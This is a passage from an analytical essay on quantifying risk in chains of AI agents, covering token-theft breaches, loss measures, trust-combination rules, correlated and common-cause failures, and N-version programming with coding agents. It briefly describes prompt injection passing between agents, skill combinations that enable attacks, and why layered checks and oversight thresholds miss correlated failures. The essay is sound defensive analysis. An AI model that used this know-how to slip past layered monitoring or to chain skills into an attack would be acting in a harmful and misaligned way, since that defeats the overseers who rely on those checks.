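Salesloft said an intruder was in its GitHub account between March and June 2025, and later got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled the tokens on 20 August. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that Google knew of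 more than 700 potentially affected organizations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). TechRadar's *Grubhub says hackers stole company data in recent breach* puts the number of confirmed victims at 31 or more.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, used Drift for the minor task of letting visitors to its website get in touch. But the chatbot's token could read Cloudflare's support cases, and on 17 August the thief copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes. The token's limits also limited the theft. The thief didn't get the files attached to the cases, and Cloudflare found no intrusion into its other systems. Some customers had also linked email accounts to Drift, and Larsen and colleagues report that the thief could reach only the accounts set up for the integration and no others on the same company's domain.

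The theft put more at risk than the data the tokens could read. Customers sometimes paste passwords and access keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let software use its service) in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. In Miller and Shapiro's model, reading data gives a program information but never access. But in most real systems a key is a piece of text, so permission to read can become permission to act. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) quotes Cory Michal, a security executive at AppOmni, as saying that canceling the Drift tokens closed the original path but that other stolen secrets stay valid until each customer replaces them. IT Brew also relays a report that attackers used data from the Drift thefts against the food delivery company Grubhub, which confirmed a breach in January 2026.

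A similar theft in June 2026 started from a credential that had no task. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), attackers entered Klue, a market research platform, with a dormant credential created for an abandoned prototype. They added code that collected customers' tokens, then used the tokens to copy data from customers' sales systems. Klue could have deleted the credential without any loss when the prototype ended.

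Drift's customers could set limits on the token, but a software library usually runs inside the caller's own program and can reach everything that program can. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes two malicious versions of its library, which programs use to call many different language models. Both went online on 24 March 2026 and stayed up for about 40 minutes. They appear to have searched the machines that ran them for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys. Although the library's job is to pass requests along, callers risked losing any secret their programs could reach.

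### How damages add

When a caller uses several components, its expected loss is exactly the sum of theirs, as in the research assistant's table. In every possible month, the caller's total loss is the loss from component A plus the loss from component B, so its average loss is the average loss from A plus the average loss from B. This holds whether or not A and B fail in the same months.

The chance of a very large loss behaves differently. Suppose two components each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss.

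| | Independent failures | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of losing anything | 1.99% | 1% |
| Chance of losing $2 million | 0.01% | 1% |

A company that could survive losing $1 million but not $2 million is a hundred times more likely to fail in the right-hand column.

The sum also assumes that the components' damages can be added together. It is too high if two components' figures include the same loss, an overlap that Kaplan and Garrick warn about. It is too low when permissions that are harmless separately become harmful together.

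### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Banks commonly measure the size of a bad loss by value-at-risk. At the 95% level, this is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 5% chance of exceeding. A component with a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing has a value-at-risk of 0, because its chance of losing more than 0 is below 5%.

If two such components fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the pair has a value-at-risk of 100, even though each component has a value-at-risk of zero and looks free of risk on its own. A caller that uses 20 such components, also independent, would lose money in 56% of periods.

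Conditional value-at-risk, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For one of these components, the worst 5% consists of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, for an average of 80. For the independent pair, it consists of the 0.16% in which both fail and 4.84% in which one does:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

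| 95% level | Each component | Sum of the two | Pair, independent | Pair, always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Value-at-risk | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |

Value-at-risk is zero for the pair that always fails together, because a loss of 200 happens only 4% of the time. It therefore makes the more dangerous arrangement look safer.

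When the damages from components add, a system's conditional value-at-risk, such as its average loss across its worst 5% of cases, cannot exceed the sum of its components' figures. In a system with two components, A and B, A's average loss across the system's worst 5% of cases cannot be higher than its average across its own worst 5%, and the same holds for B. The system's figure is the sum of A's and B's averages across the system's worst cases, so it cannot exceed the sum of their separate figures. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner et al., 1999), which the Delegation Risk Framework lists among its foundations, includes this property, subadditivity, among its axioms for a sound measure of risk. A caller can therefore add up its components' figures to get a safe upper limit, even when nobody knows how their failures are related.

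Whether conditional value-at-risk distinguishes two risks can depend on the level chosen. In Gooen's table, the misread paper and the malicious deployment each have an expected loss of $100. At the 95% level, they also have the same conditional value-at-risk, $2,000, because in both cases all the losses fall within the worst 5% of outcomes. At 99.9%, it is $5,000 for the misread paper and $100,000 for the malicious deployment. Value-at-risk at 99.9% is also $5,000 for the misread paper, but zero for the malicious deployment.

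Conditional value-at-risk is harder to estimate because it depends on the size and frequency of the rarest losses, for which there is the least evidence. However, the limits on a component's authority can put an upper bound on it without any failure data. Conditional value-at-risk is an average of losses, so it cannot exceed the largest possible loss. If the Code Deployer can reach only one project worth $50,000, its conditional value-at-risk is at most $50,000 at every level.

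### Dividing a total among components

A caller who knows the system's total risk may want to know how much each component contributes, for example to decide which one to restrict. For expected loss, each component contributes its own expected loss. But for conditional value-at-risk, the components' separate figures usually add up to more than the total. *Core Concepts* recommends Euler allocation, and the Delegation Risk Framework's reading list refers to Tasche's 2008 paper on the method. Euler allocation gives each component a share equal to the rate at which the system's total would rise if all of that component's losses grew by the same small percentage. If doubling every loss doubles the total, as it does for conditional value-at-risk, the shares add up to the total, by a theorem of Euler's.

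For conditional value-at-risk, a component's share is its average loss in the system's worst cases. For example, Gooen's table gives a 0.5% monthly chance that the Coordinator grants excessive permissions, at a loss of $100,000, and a 5% chance that the Code Deployer ships buggy code, at a loss of $20,000. If the two are independent, the worst 1% of months, which are the ones that count at the 99% level, consists of the 0.5% with excessive permissions and another 0.5% with only a bug.

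| | Coordinator | Code Deployer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, separately | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Euler share of the system's figure | $50,000 | $10,500 | $60,500 |

The Code Deployer has the higher expected loss, but the Coordinator accounts for more than four fifths of the damage in the worst months. A caller worried about a ruinous month should therefore restrict the Coordinator first.

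Euler allocation can divide a loss only after someone has decided which component it belongs to. When a planted instruction passes from the Summarizer through the Coordinator to the Code Deployer, the company could record the resulting million-dollar breach under any of the three. If it records the breach under the Code Deployer, where the damage happened, the Summarizer will look harmless, and nobody will have a reason to check what it passes on.

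## Rules for combining risk along a chain of calls

The calculations so far start from a list of harm modes, each with its own probability and damage. Gooen also proposes a shorter method that uses neither probabilities nor damages. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Inheritance Algorithms* assigns every arrow in the call graph a trust weight between 0 and 1, and uses a rule to combine the weights along a chain into a single score. In its example, a principal P (the person who starts the chain) trusts a coordinator C at 0.8, and C trusts an executor E, which carries out the task, at 0.7. Gooen gives four candidate rules for calculating P's trust in E.

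| Rule | Calculation | P's trust in E |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | smaller of 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 + 0.7) | 0.747 |
| Discounted multiplication | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.504 |

The choice of rule can change how much oversight is recommended. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Inheritance Calculator* recommends active human oversight for scores between 40% and 60%, better logs and periodic review between 60% and 80%, and standard monitoring above 80%. It would therefore recommend active human oversight for E under multiplication, but only better logs and periodic review under the minimum.

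*Core Concepts* recommends that most systems start with multiplication, but says the right rule depends on what "trust" means. The closest thing to a definition is on the calculator page, which describes trust as the "probability of correct behavior". Under that definition, C does its part correctly with probability 0.8 and E with probability 0.7, so each score in the table should be the probability of some event.

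### What each number is the probability of

**Multiplication.** The 0.56 is the probability that C and E both do their parts correctly, provided that 0.7 is E's success rate on the requests that C handled correctly. If 0.7 is E's success rate on all its work, the calculation needs a further assumption, which Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) state in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. Given that the hand-off between two agents is in order, the second agent's chance of success must not depend on whether the first did its job.

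This can fail even when neither component affects the other, because some requests are harder for both. Suppose that on half of all requests C is always right and E is right 90% of the time, and that on the other half the rates are 60% and 50%. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.7. But if the failures are independent within each half, both components are right on 90% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. *agent-risk* (2026), which covers changes to AI agents, proves more generally that separate records of two components give their joint risk only if the components fail independently once their shared circumstances are fixed, and otherwise give only a range.

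Gooen calls multiplication the most conservative choice, although discounting gives a lower score. Multiplication can even give too high a score. If C and E tended to fail on different requests, both could be right on as few as half of all requests.

**Minimum.** Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the probability of every component succeeding can't exceed the reliability of the weakest one. This minimum is a best case, because the chain reaches 0.70 only if E also fails on every request that C gets wrong. It also doesn't depend on the length of the chain. For five components that each work 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.9, while multiplying their reliabilities gives 0.59.

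The Delegation Risk Framework recommends taking the minimum weight when the caller trusts the verification at each stage. But verification should change the weights. If a check finds and repairs all of C's mistakes, C's weight becomes 1, and multiplying it by E's weight of 0.7 gives 0.7, which happens to equal the minimum. If C's weight were 0.7 and E's 0.8, the same check would raise the product to 0.8, but the minimum of the original weights would still be 0.7.

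The minimum suits security clearances, another use that Gooen suggests. Clearances are levels, not probabilities. A document can pass along a chain only if everyone in it is cleared for that document, so the lowest clearance determines what the chain may handle.

**Harmonic mean.** The harmonic mean exceeds the lower weight whenever the two weights differ, so 0.747 cannot be the probability that C and E are both right, however their failures are related. The calculator page presents the harmonic mean as a balance between multiplication, which it calls too pessimistic, and the minimum, which it calls too optimistic. But for the page's own example of 0.9 and 0.8, multiplication gives 0.72, the minimum 0.8 and the harmonic mean 0.847. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that every average in a family that includes the harmonic mean lies between the lowest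 value and the ordinary average. If P trusted C completely and C trusted E at 0.5, the rule would give 0.667, and a flawless intermediary would make E look more reliable than it is.

The harmonic mean gives the share of calls that succeed when the caller repeats each step until it works. C then needs 1.25 calls on average and E needs 1.43, so two successful steps take 2.68 calls, and 74.7% of all calls succeed. This is useful for estimating how many calls retries will add.

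Gooen's electrical analogy, which treats trust weights as conductances, errs in the opposite direction. Conductances of 0.8 and 0.7 in series combine to 0.373, but two components that are right 80% and 70% of the time must both be right together at least 50% of the time.

**Discounted multiplication.** Gooen explains the extra 0.9 as the overhead or uncertainty that each hop adds. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' formula for a chain, such a factor is specifically the probability that the hand-off is done properly. On that reading, 0.504 is the probability that C does its part and passes the task on properly, and that E then does its part.

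This calculation is right only if someone has measured the 0.9 for this particular hand-off. The 0.7 must also be E's success rate on tasks that reach it intact, or the calculation counts hand-off errors twice. Gooen applies the discount once, for the step from C to E, but P's request to C can also go wrong, and a second factor of 0.9 would lower the score to 0.454. If the discount stands for P's ignorance about a link, it is a safety margin and not a probability, because a link doesn't fail more often when nobody has measured it.

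### Two routes to the same executor

Suppose P can reach E through either of two coordinators, each with a weight of 0.8, and both trust E at 0.7. Each route scores 0.56. To combine routes, Gooen's sample code for the multiplicative method computes the chance that at least one works, as if they were independent:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.81

P now trusts E more than either coordinator does, because the calculation counts E's reliability twice, as though there were two executors. If E either can or can't do the task, whichever coordinator calls it, P succeeds when E can do it and at least one coordinator works. The probability of this is 0.7 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.672. More routes can bring it closer to 0.7 but never above it. But the code would give E a score of 0.9997 with ten routes, so a component could get almost full trust just by having many callers.

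The 0.81 would be right if E's second attempt were independent of the first and P could recognize the good result. Even then, it would describe the two attempts together, not E alone. If P needs both routes to be right because each will deploy something, adding the second route lowers the chance of success. That chance is 0.56 with one coordinator and 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.448 with two, assuming E can do the task on both attempts or on neither.

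The Delegation Risk Framework itself notes that the 0.81 formula assumes independence, and offers three alternatives:

- **The best route** gives 0.56, which is too low if either route is enough and too high if P needs both.
- **A weighted average** also gives 0.56 here. It is exact if P sends each request down one route and the weights are the shares of requests that take each.
- **Dempster's rule**, a method for combining evidence from independent sources, gives 0.81 if the remaining 0.44 on each route means "don't know", and 0.62 if it means "untrustworthy".

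The calculator page misleadingly calls the same formula the "weakest link" rule. The formula turns 0.9 and 0.8 into 0.98, which is higher than either input and is the probability that at least one of two redundant components works. A reader who chose the rule by its name for an ordinary chain, where both components must work, would overestimate the chain's reliability.

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, avoid this double counting in a controller that decides which results of an automated scientific workflow to release. Their method counts a fault in a shared step once, even when it reaches a result by several branches. It estimates the probability that each result is invalid with a statistical model fitted to 2,000 labeled examples, instead of multiplying the reliabilities of steps as if they were independent. On held-out data, the estimates differed from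 the observed frequencies by one to two percentage points on average. The faults were artificial, so the probabilities hold only for that mixture of faults.

### The noisy-OR rule

The formula that *Before Agents Speak* uses to predict false statements by AI agents is called noisy-OR. It treats the agent's own error, with probability π, and infection by each agent it listens to as independent causes, any one of which is enough. If agent j is wrong with probability hⱼ and its error infects the listener with probability tⱼ, the listener is wrong with probability

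h = 1 − (1 − π) × (1 − t₁h₁) × (1 − t₂h₂) × …

In Gooen's chain, C fails with probability 0.2 and E makes its own errors with probability 0.3. If every error by C also makes E fail (t = 1), E is wrong with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Multiplying the success probabilities is therefore the special case of noisy-OR in which nothing masks an error. If only half of C's errors make E fail (t = 0.5), the chain is right with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.63.

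Noisy-OR can also count a shared source twice. Suppose agent A makes a false statement with probability 0.3 and tells B and C, who believe it, add no errors of their own, and report to D. D is wrong exactly when A is, so its risk is 0.3, but the formula gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

Loops cause a similar problem. If two agents each start with a false belief with probability 0.1, always believe each other, and make no further errors, the final risk for both should be 0.19, the chance that at least one starts out wrong. *Before Agents Speak* handles loops by applying the formula repeatedly, and its accuracy levels off after about three rounds. In this example, three rounds give 0.34, and further rounds would approach 1, because the formula counts the same initial errors again in each round.

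The method learns the infection probabilities from labeled examples, so training may partly correct for this. Anyone who put directly measured infection rates into the formula instead would get the inflated figures.

### PageRank-style scores

Gooen also adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages by the links they receive. In the Delegation Risk Framework's sample code, a principal has a fixed score of 1, and every other component's score is

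0.15 + 0.85 × (sum over its callers of caller's score × share of that caller's trust)

The share is the trust weight on one arrow divided by the total weight on all the caller's outgoing arrows. If a principal has only one delegate, the share is 1, so the delegate scores 0.15 + 0.85 = 1.0 whether the principal trusts it at 0.1 or 0.9. In the chain from P to C to E, C and E both score 1.0.

If P adds a second delegate with the same weight, each drops to 0.575, although nobody has learned anything bad about the first. If two coordinators call the same E, the code gives E a score of 1.13, which is more than full trust.

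Dividing by the total makes sense in ordinary PageRank, where a page's score is the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend there. If the weights were shares of calls, a corrected version could estimate how much of a system's work reaches each component. A high score would be a reason to test that component more thoroughly, because more requests depend on it.

### Trust scores and risk figures

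The most consequential confusion is in the research assistant example, where the human trusts the Coordinator at 0.95 and the Coordinator trusts the Code Deployer at 0.85. The Delegation Risk Framework multiplies these trust values to get 0.8075 and concludes that about 19% of the Code Deployer's potential damage reaches the human.

If the weights are probabilities of correct behavior, the remaining 19% is the chance that at least one of the two links fails, not a share of the damage. When the Code Deployer releases buggy code and nothing intercepts it, the human bears the whole $20,000. Applying the 19% to the Code Deployer's expected loss of $1,100 would leave the human with about $212, but the example's total of $1,770 includes the full $1,100.

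The 19% reading also gives an absurd result when trust is complete. If the human trusted the Coordinator completely and the Coordinator trusted the Code Deployer completely, the human would inherit none of the damage, however dangerous the Code Deployer was. The share of the damage that reaches the human depends on whether anything stops it on the way. With Gooen's verifier in place, that share is 1% for malicious code and 100% for ordinary bugs.

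The trust weights don't match the harm modes either:

| Component | Trust weight | Implied chance of failure | Chance of a listed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.95 | 5% | about 1.5% |
| Summarizer | 0.90 | 10% | about 2.1% |
| Code Deployer | 0.85 | 15% | about 5% |

Some failures may be harmless, which could explain the gap, but nobody could work out one column from the other.

A risk figure such as expected loss is measured in dollars or lives and, as the Delegation Risk Framework acknowledges, is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. A trust score has no unit and doesn't account for how much damage a failure could do. The Code Deployer's trust score of 0.8075 would put it in the calculator's lightest category, standard monitoring, although a malicious release could cost $1,000,000.

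Tomašev and colleagues define trust as a threshold that a delegator sets for a particular context, and reputation as an agent's public record of reliability. Multiplying two trust thresholds has no clear meaning, because a threshold is a standard for judging a record. Reputations are closer to probabilities, but an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

Nipu and colleagues deliberately set trust below reliability by counting each failure more heavily than each success. When failures count three times as much, an agent that passes 90% of its checks has a trust score of 0.75. This is sensible for deciding when to withdraw permissions, but multiplying the scores of two such agents gives 0.56, which is lower than the 0.81 probability that both pass if they are independent.

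### The worst-class rule

Some organizations use risk classes such as low, medium and high instead of numbers. Under the worst-class rule, a workflow takes the highest class of any of its steps. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies the same principle within a single agent. In its example, an agent that uses tools ranks as high risk because it scores 3 on two risk dimensions, the reach of the system and the paths by which data can leave it, even though its average across the framework's dimensions is only 2.08.

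The worst-class rule works best for authority, because a caller's indirect authority covers whatever it can make other components do, no matter how many other steps are safe. Reading a component's output doesn't give the caller that authority. Narayanan and Nagaraj keep an agent's class separate from its current status, and base the class on the agent's own impact, autonomy and tools. Their reporting formatter stays in the lowest class although some of its inputs trace back to a top-class agent that totals portfolio risk. That is reasonable if the formatter only reads the results. If it could order trades through another agent, it should inherit that agent's class. Their graph uses the same arrow for reading an agent's output and for directing its actions, so it can't show where the worst-class rule applies.

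*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) gives a numerical version. Several agents fly a drone from room to room, and each agent's loss depends on how close it brings the drone to an obstacle. The loss for the whole flight is the largest of these, since the closest approach determines how safe the flight was. They note that when losses are costs, it is natural to add them. A month with a $100,000 misuse of permissions and a $20,000 outage costs $120,000, while counting only the worst step would give $100,000.

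They also estimate the flight's value-at-risk. At the 95% level, they divide the allowed 5% among the agents. With two agents, one might get 2% and the other 3%. For each agent, they find the loss it exceeds no more often than its share allows, then take the larger of the two losses. The whole flight exceeds that figure at most 5% of the time, even if the agents' losses are related, because the chance that either agent exceeds its own figure is at most the sum of the two shares.

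A class rule fails when steps are dangerous only in combination. Skills are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) searches for pairs of skills that each pass a safety policy alone but whose combined abilities match a forbidden pattern. A skill that reads private files and another that posts to the web could form such a pair.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) measures the effect with agents built on different language models. One skill finds a target and another acts on it. Attacks never succeeded when agents had only the first skill, and succeeded 1.4% of the time on average with only the second. With both, they succeeded 33.6% or 35.9% of the time, depending on the test condition, and over 90% of the time with DeepSeek-V4. If both skills are classed as low-risk, the worst-class rule classes the pair as low-risk too. *Agent Reliability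 Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) deals with this by recording a separate "emergent class" for a chain of agents and testing the system as a whole. The rule can also overstate risk, because one high-risk step pushes a whole workflow into the top class.

### Matching the rule to the question

*Evaluating cyclic risk propagation through an organization*, an article in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, compares three rules and applies the approach to the United States Air Force. One passes on risk only from the worst supporting unit, another multiplies probabilities, and the third adds up all direct and indirect contributions. The article concludes that multiplication is the most robust to variation in the inputs. That is an advantage when the inputs are guesses, but it doesn't make multiplication correct, since a rule that always gave 0.5 would be even more robust. The information the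 caller needs is a better basis for choosing a rule.

| Question | Rule | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| How often does every step go right? | Multiplication, with a factor for each hand-off | Each rate comes from cases in which the earlier steps went right |
| What is the highest that figure could be? | Minimum | The individual rates are correct |
| How often does at least one of two routes work? | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | The routes fail independently, so they cannot share a component that may fail on both |
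| How often is an agent wrong when some errors don't spread? | Noisy-OR | Causes are independent, with no shared sources or loops |
| What share of calls succeed if the caller retries each step? | Harmonic mean | The caller notices every failure, and retries are independent |
| Which components does most of the work reach? | PageRank-style score, corrected | Weights are shares of calls |
| What is the most harmful single step the workflow can take? | Worst class | The classes reflect what each step can do |

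No rule in the table tells the human how much they stand to lose, which still takes an expected-loss calculation.

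## What happens when components fail together

Multiplying the reliabilities of two components usually assumes that they fail independently. AI components often don't, because they run on the same model, use the same documents or perform poorly on the same requests. Their failures are then positively dependent, meaning they occur together more often than independent failures would. Whether this raises or lowers the caller's risk depends on how the caller arranges the components.

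Suppose two components each fail on 10% of requests.

| Overlap between failures | Both fail | Series arrangement fails | Redundant pair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fail together | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Always fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The series arrangement's failure rate is 10% + 10% minus the overlap, and the redundant pair's is the overlap itself. Each extra percentage point of overlap therefore lowers the series failure rate by one point and raises the redundant pair's by one point. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, for any two components, the chance that both work and the chance that both fail exceed the estimates that assume independence by the same amount, called the covariance.

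Going from independence to complete dependence lowers the chain's risk by nine percentage points, roughly halving it, and raises the redundant pair's risk by nine points, multiplying it by ten. A caller who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be somewhat too pessimistic about a chain and may be far too optimistic about a backup. Dependence also makes majority voting riskier, as it does a backup. If three components each fail on 10% of requests, the vote fails on 2.8% of requests when their failures are independent and on 10% when they always fail together.

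### What individual failure rates guarantee

A caller who knows only how often each component fails can still put limits on the combined rate. These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which hold for any kind of dependence. For n components with failure rates q₁ to qₙ, they are:

- **Series:** largest q ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ
- **Redundant:** q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ smallest q

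If the sum in the first line exceeds 1, the limit is 1. If the left side of the second line is negative, the limit is 0. The upper limit for a series arrangement is also called the union bound.

The individual failure rates alone are not enough to tighten these limits. If two components each fail on ten of 100 requests, their failures could fall on the same ten requests or on twenty different ones, and the individual rates would be the same in both cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the same construction for any number of components, laying the failures end to end for one extreme and stacking them on top of one another for the other.

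With four components that each work 75% of the time, the limits are too wide to be useful. Each component fails on 25 requests in 100, so the chain's reliability could be anything from 0, if no two components fail on the same request, to 75%, if they all fail on the same requests. If the failures were independent, it would be 32%. More generally, the guaranteed reliability of a chain of n components is zero whenever their average reliability is at or below 1 − 1/n, which is 90% for ten components and 99% for a hundred.

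The limits are much narrower for short chains of reliable parts. In Gooen's research assistant, a job that needs both a true summary (which fails with probability 0.02) and working code (0.05) fails between 5% and 7% of the time. If the failures are independent, the rate is 6.9%, close to the top of that range. Reliable parts narrow the limits much less in redundant arrangements. Two checks that miss 2% and 5% of bad releases could together miss between 0% and 2%, or 0.1% if their misses are independent. The upper limit is always the miss rate of the better check, so individual rates alone can never show that a second check adds anything.

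### Common causes and the beta factor

To do better, the caller has to know something about why the components fail together. Safety engineers call several failures with one shared cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures can defeat redundancy and that the nuclear industry led the work on them, starting with guidance in the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups components likely to fail together because they share, for example, a manufacturer, maintenance or an environment. For AI systems, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements* lists shared training data, a shared model provider or database, and design by a single team with the same blind spots.

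The simplest model, the beta-factor model, splits each component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from a common cause that takes out every component in the group, and the rest are the component's own and independent. If each of n components fails with probability q, then approximately

P(all n fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Consider layers of checking that each miss 10% of threats, and suppose that half of those misses have a common cause (β = 0.5).

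| Layers | Threats missed if independent | Threats missed if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.001% |

The second layer removes nearly half of the risk and later layers remove almost nothing, because the 5% of threats that exploit the common cause get past every layer. To lower the risk further, the caller has to reduce that 5%, for instance by adding a different kind of check. If the same three components were in series, the common cause would lower the chance that at least one fails from 27% under independence to 19%.

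The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*, a software vendor's manual page). In practice, a cause may disable two components out of three. The alpha-factor model allows for this by estimating what share of failures involve one component, two components and so on. These estimates come from records of past failures, which most AI systems don't yet have. *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, describes the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted. The NRC warns that uncertainties in this kind of modeling can also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

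### The entanglement tax

Gooen calls the ratio of actual risk to perceived risk the "entanglement tax". In an example from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Definitions*, three layers each catch 90% of threats. Together they would miss 0.1% of threats if they were independent, but they miss about 5% if they are "50% correlated", which is a tax of 50. The beta-factor model with β = 0.5 also gives about 5%, so the example works if "50% correlated" means that half of each layer's misses have a cause shared by all three.

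But "correlation" normally means the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for components that always fail together, and a coefficient of 0.5 doesn't settle the answer. One standard model, the beta-binomial, has no common cause in the engineers' sense. Threats simply differ in difficulty, and each layer has the same chance of missing a given threat, independently of the other layers. With an average miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of layers, the chance that all three miss is

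(0.1 × 1.1 × 2.1) / (1 × 2 × 3) = 3.85%

The tax is then about 39. In a common-cause model with the same correlation between pairs, 5.3% of threats get past every layer, for a tax of 53. In both models, each layer misses 10% of threats and each pair misses 5.5% together, so testing layers one at a time or in pairs can't distinguish the models.

The full range is wider. All three layers miss at most 5.5% of threats, which happens if the third layer misses a threat whenever the other two do. They all miss at least 1%, in which case each pair misses another 4.5% that the third layer catches. Each layer's misses then total 1% + 4.5% + 4.5% = 10%. A caller who has measured every pair therefore knows only that the tax is between 10 and 55.

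Bhardwaj and colleagues give a similar example for a chain. Three components each work 60% of the time, and any two both work 46.5% of the time. All three work at once 39.2% of the time under a common statistical model of dependence, but 33.0% under another pattern that matches the same single and pairwise figures. This is one reason the paper's reliability certificate can use measurements of three components at once.

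The Delegation Risk Framework's *Modeling Approaches* has a formula for the number of layers needed to reach a target miss rate, based on each layer's effectiveness and the average correlation between pairs. For layers that each catch 90% of failures, a correlation of 0.5 and a target of 0.1%, the page gives seven layers, but its formula gives twelve. If half of the misses come from a cause shared by all the layers, no number of layers is enough. The framework is also inconsistent about how many independent layers a set of correlated ones is worth. A table in *Formal Definitions* counts three layers that are "50% correlated" as 1.7 independent ones, which would mean a 2% miss rate, but the example on the same page gives about 5%.

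### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers hoped that versions written this way would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

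Six of the programs never failed, and all but four worked on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Communication between classmates is unlikely to explain the difference, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all involved programs from both universities.

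Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37, all of them among those 231. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

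Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual development methods and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson reply in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in their critics' published experiments. They also cite a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favored, which also found that failures were not independent. They add that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults in unrelated parts of the code. Checking that two components share no bug is therefore not enough to show that they fail independently.

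The reply also shows that voting helped anyway. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three with majority voting failed on about 40, a reduction of about 17-fold. Based on the individual failure rates, a caller who assumed independence would have expected the group to fail on about one, a reduction of more than 600-fold.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding-agent systems running 23 models wrote the program from the same specification in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the 69 versions passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Even among the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many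 versions made the same mistake by computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

Ron and colleagues then tested every possible group of three with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, the same number of inputs on which at least two versions failed together within each language. Voting removed the failures that occurred in only one version and left the shared ones, much as the beta-factor model predicts. These results come from one small geometrical program, so the extent of shared failure may be quite different for other work.

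### Agents that run on the same model

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested dependence between agents directly, in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and sample sizes. One agent handed a retail or financial task to a second, and ordinary code, rather than another model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent always ran Mistral's mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model, Mistral's smaller ministral-8b, or Google's gemma-3-12b-it. Each of the three pairings was tested on 6,000 tasks.

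| Second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Both fail, given that either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% | 784 |
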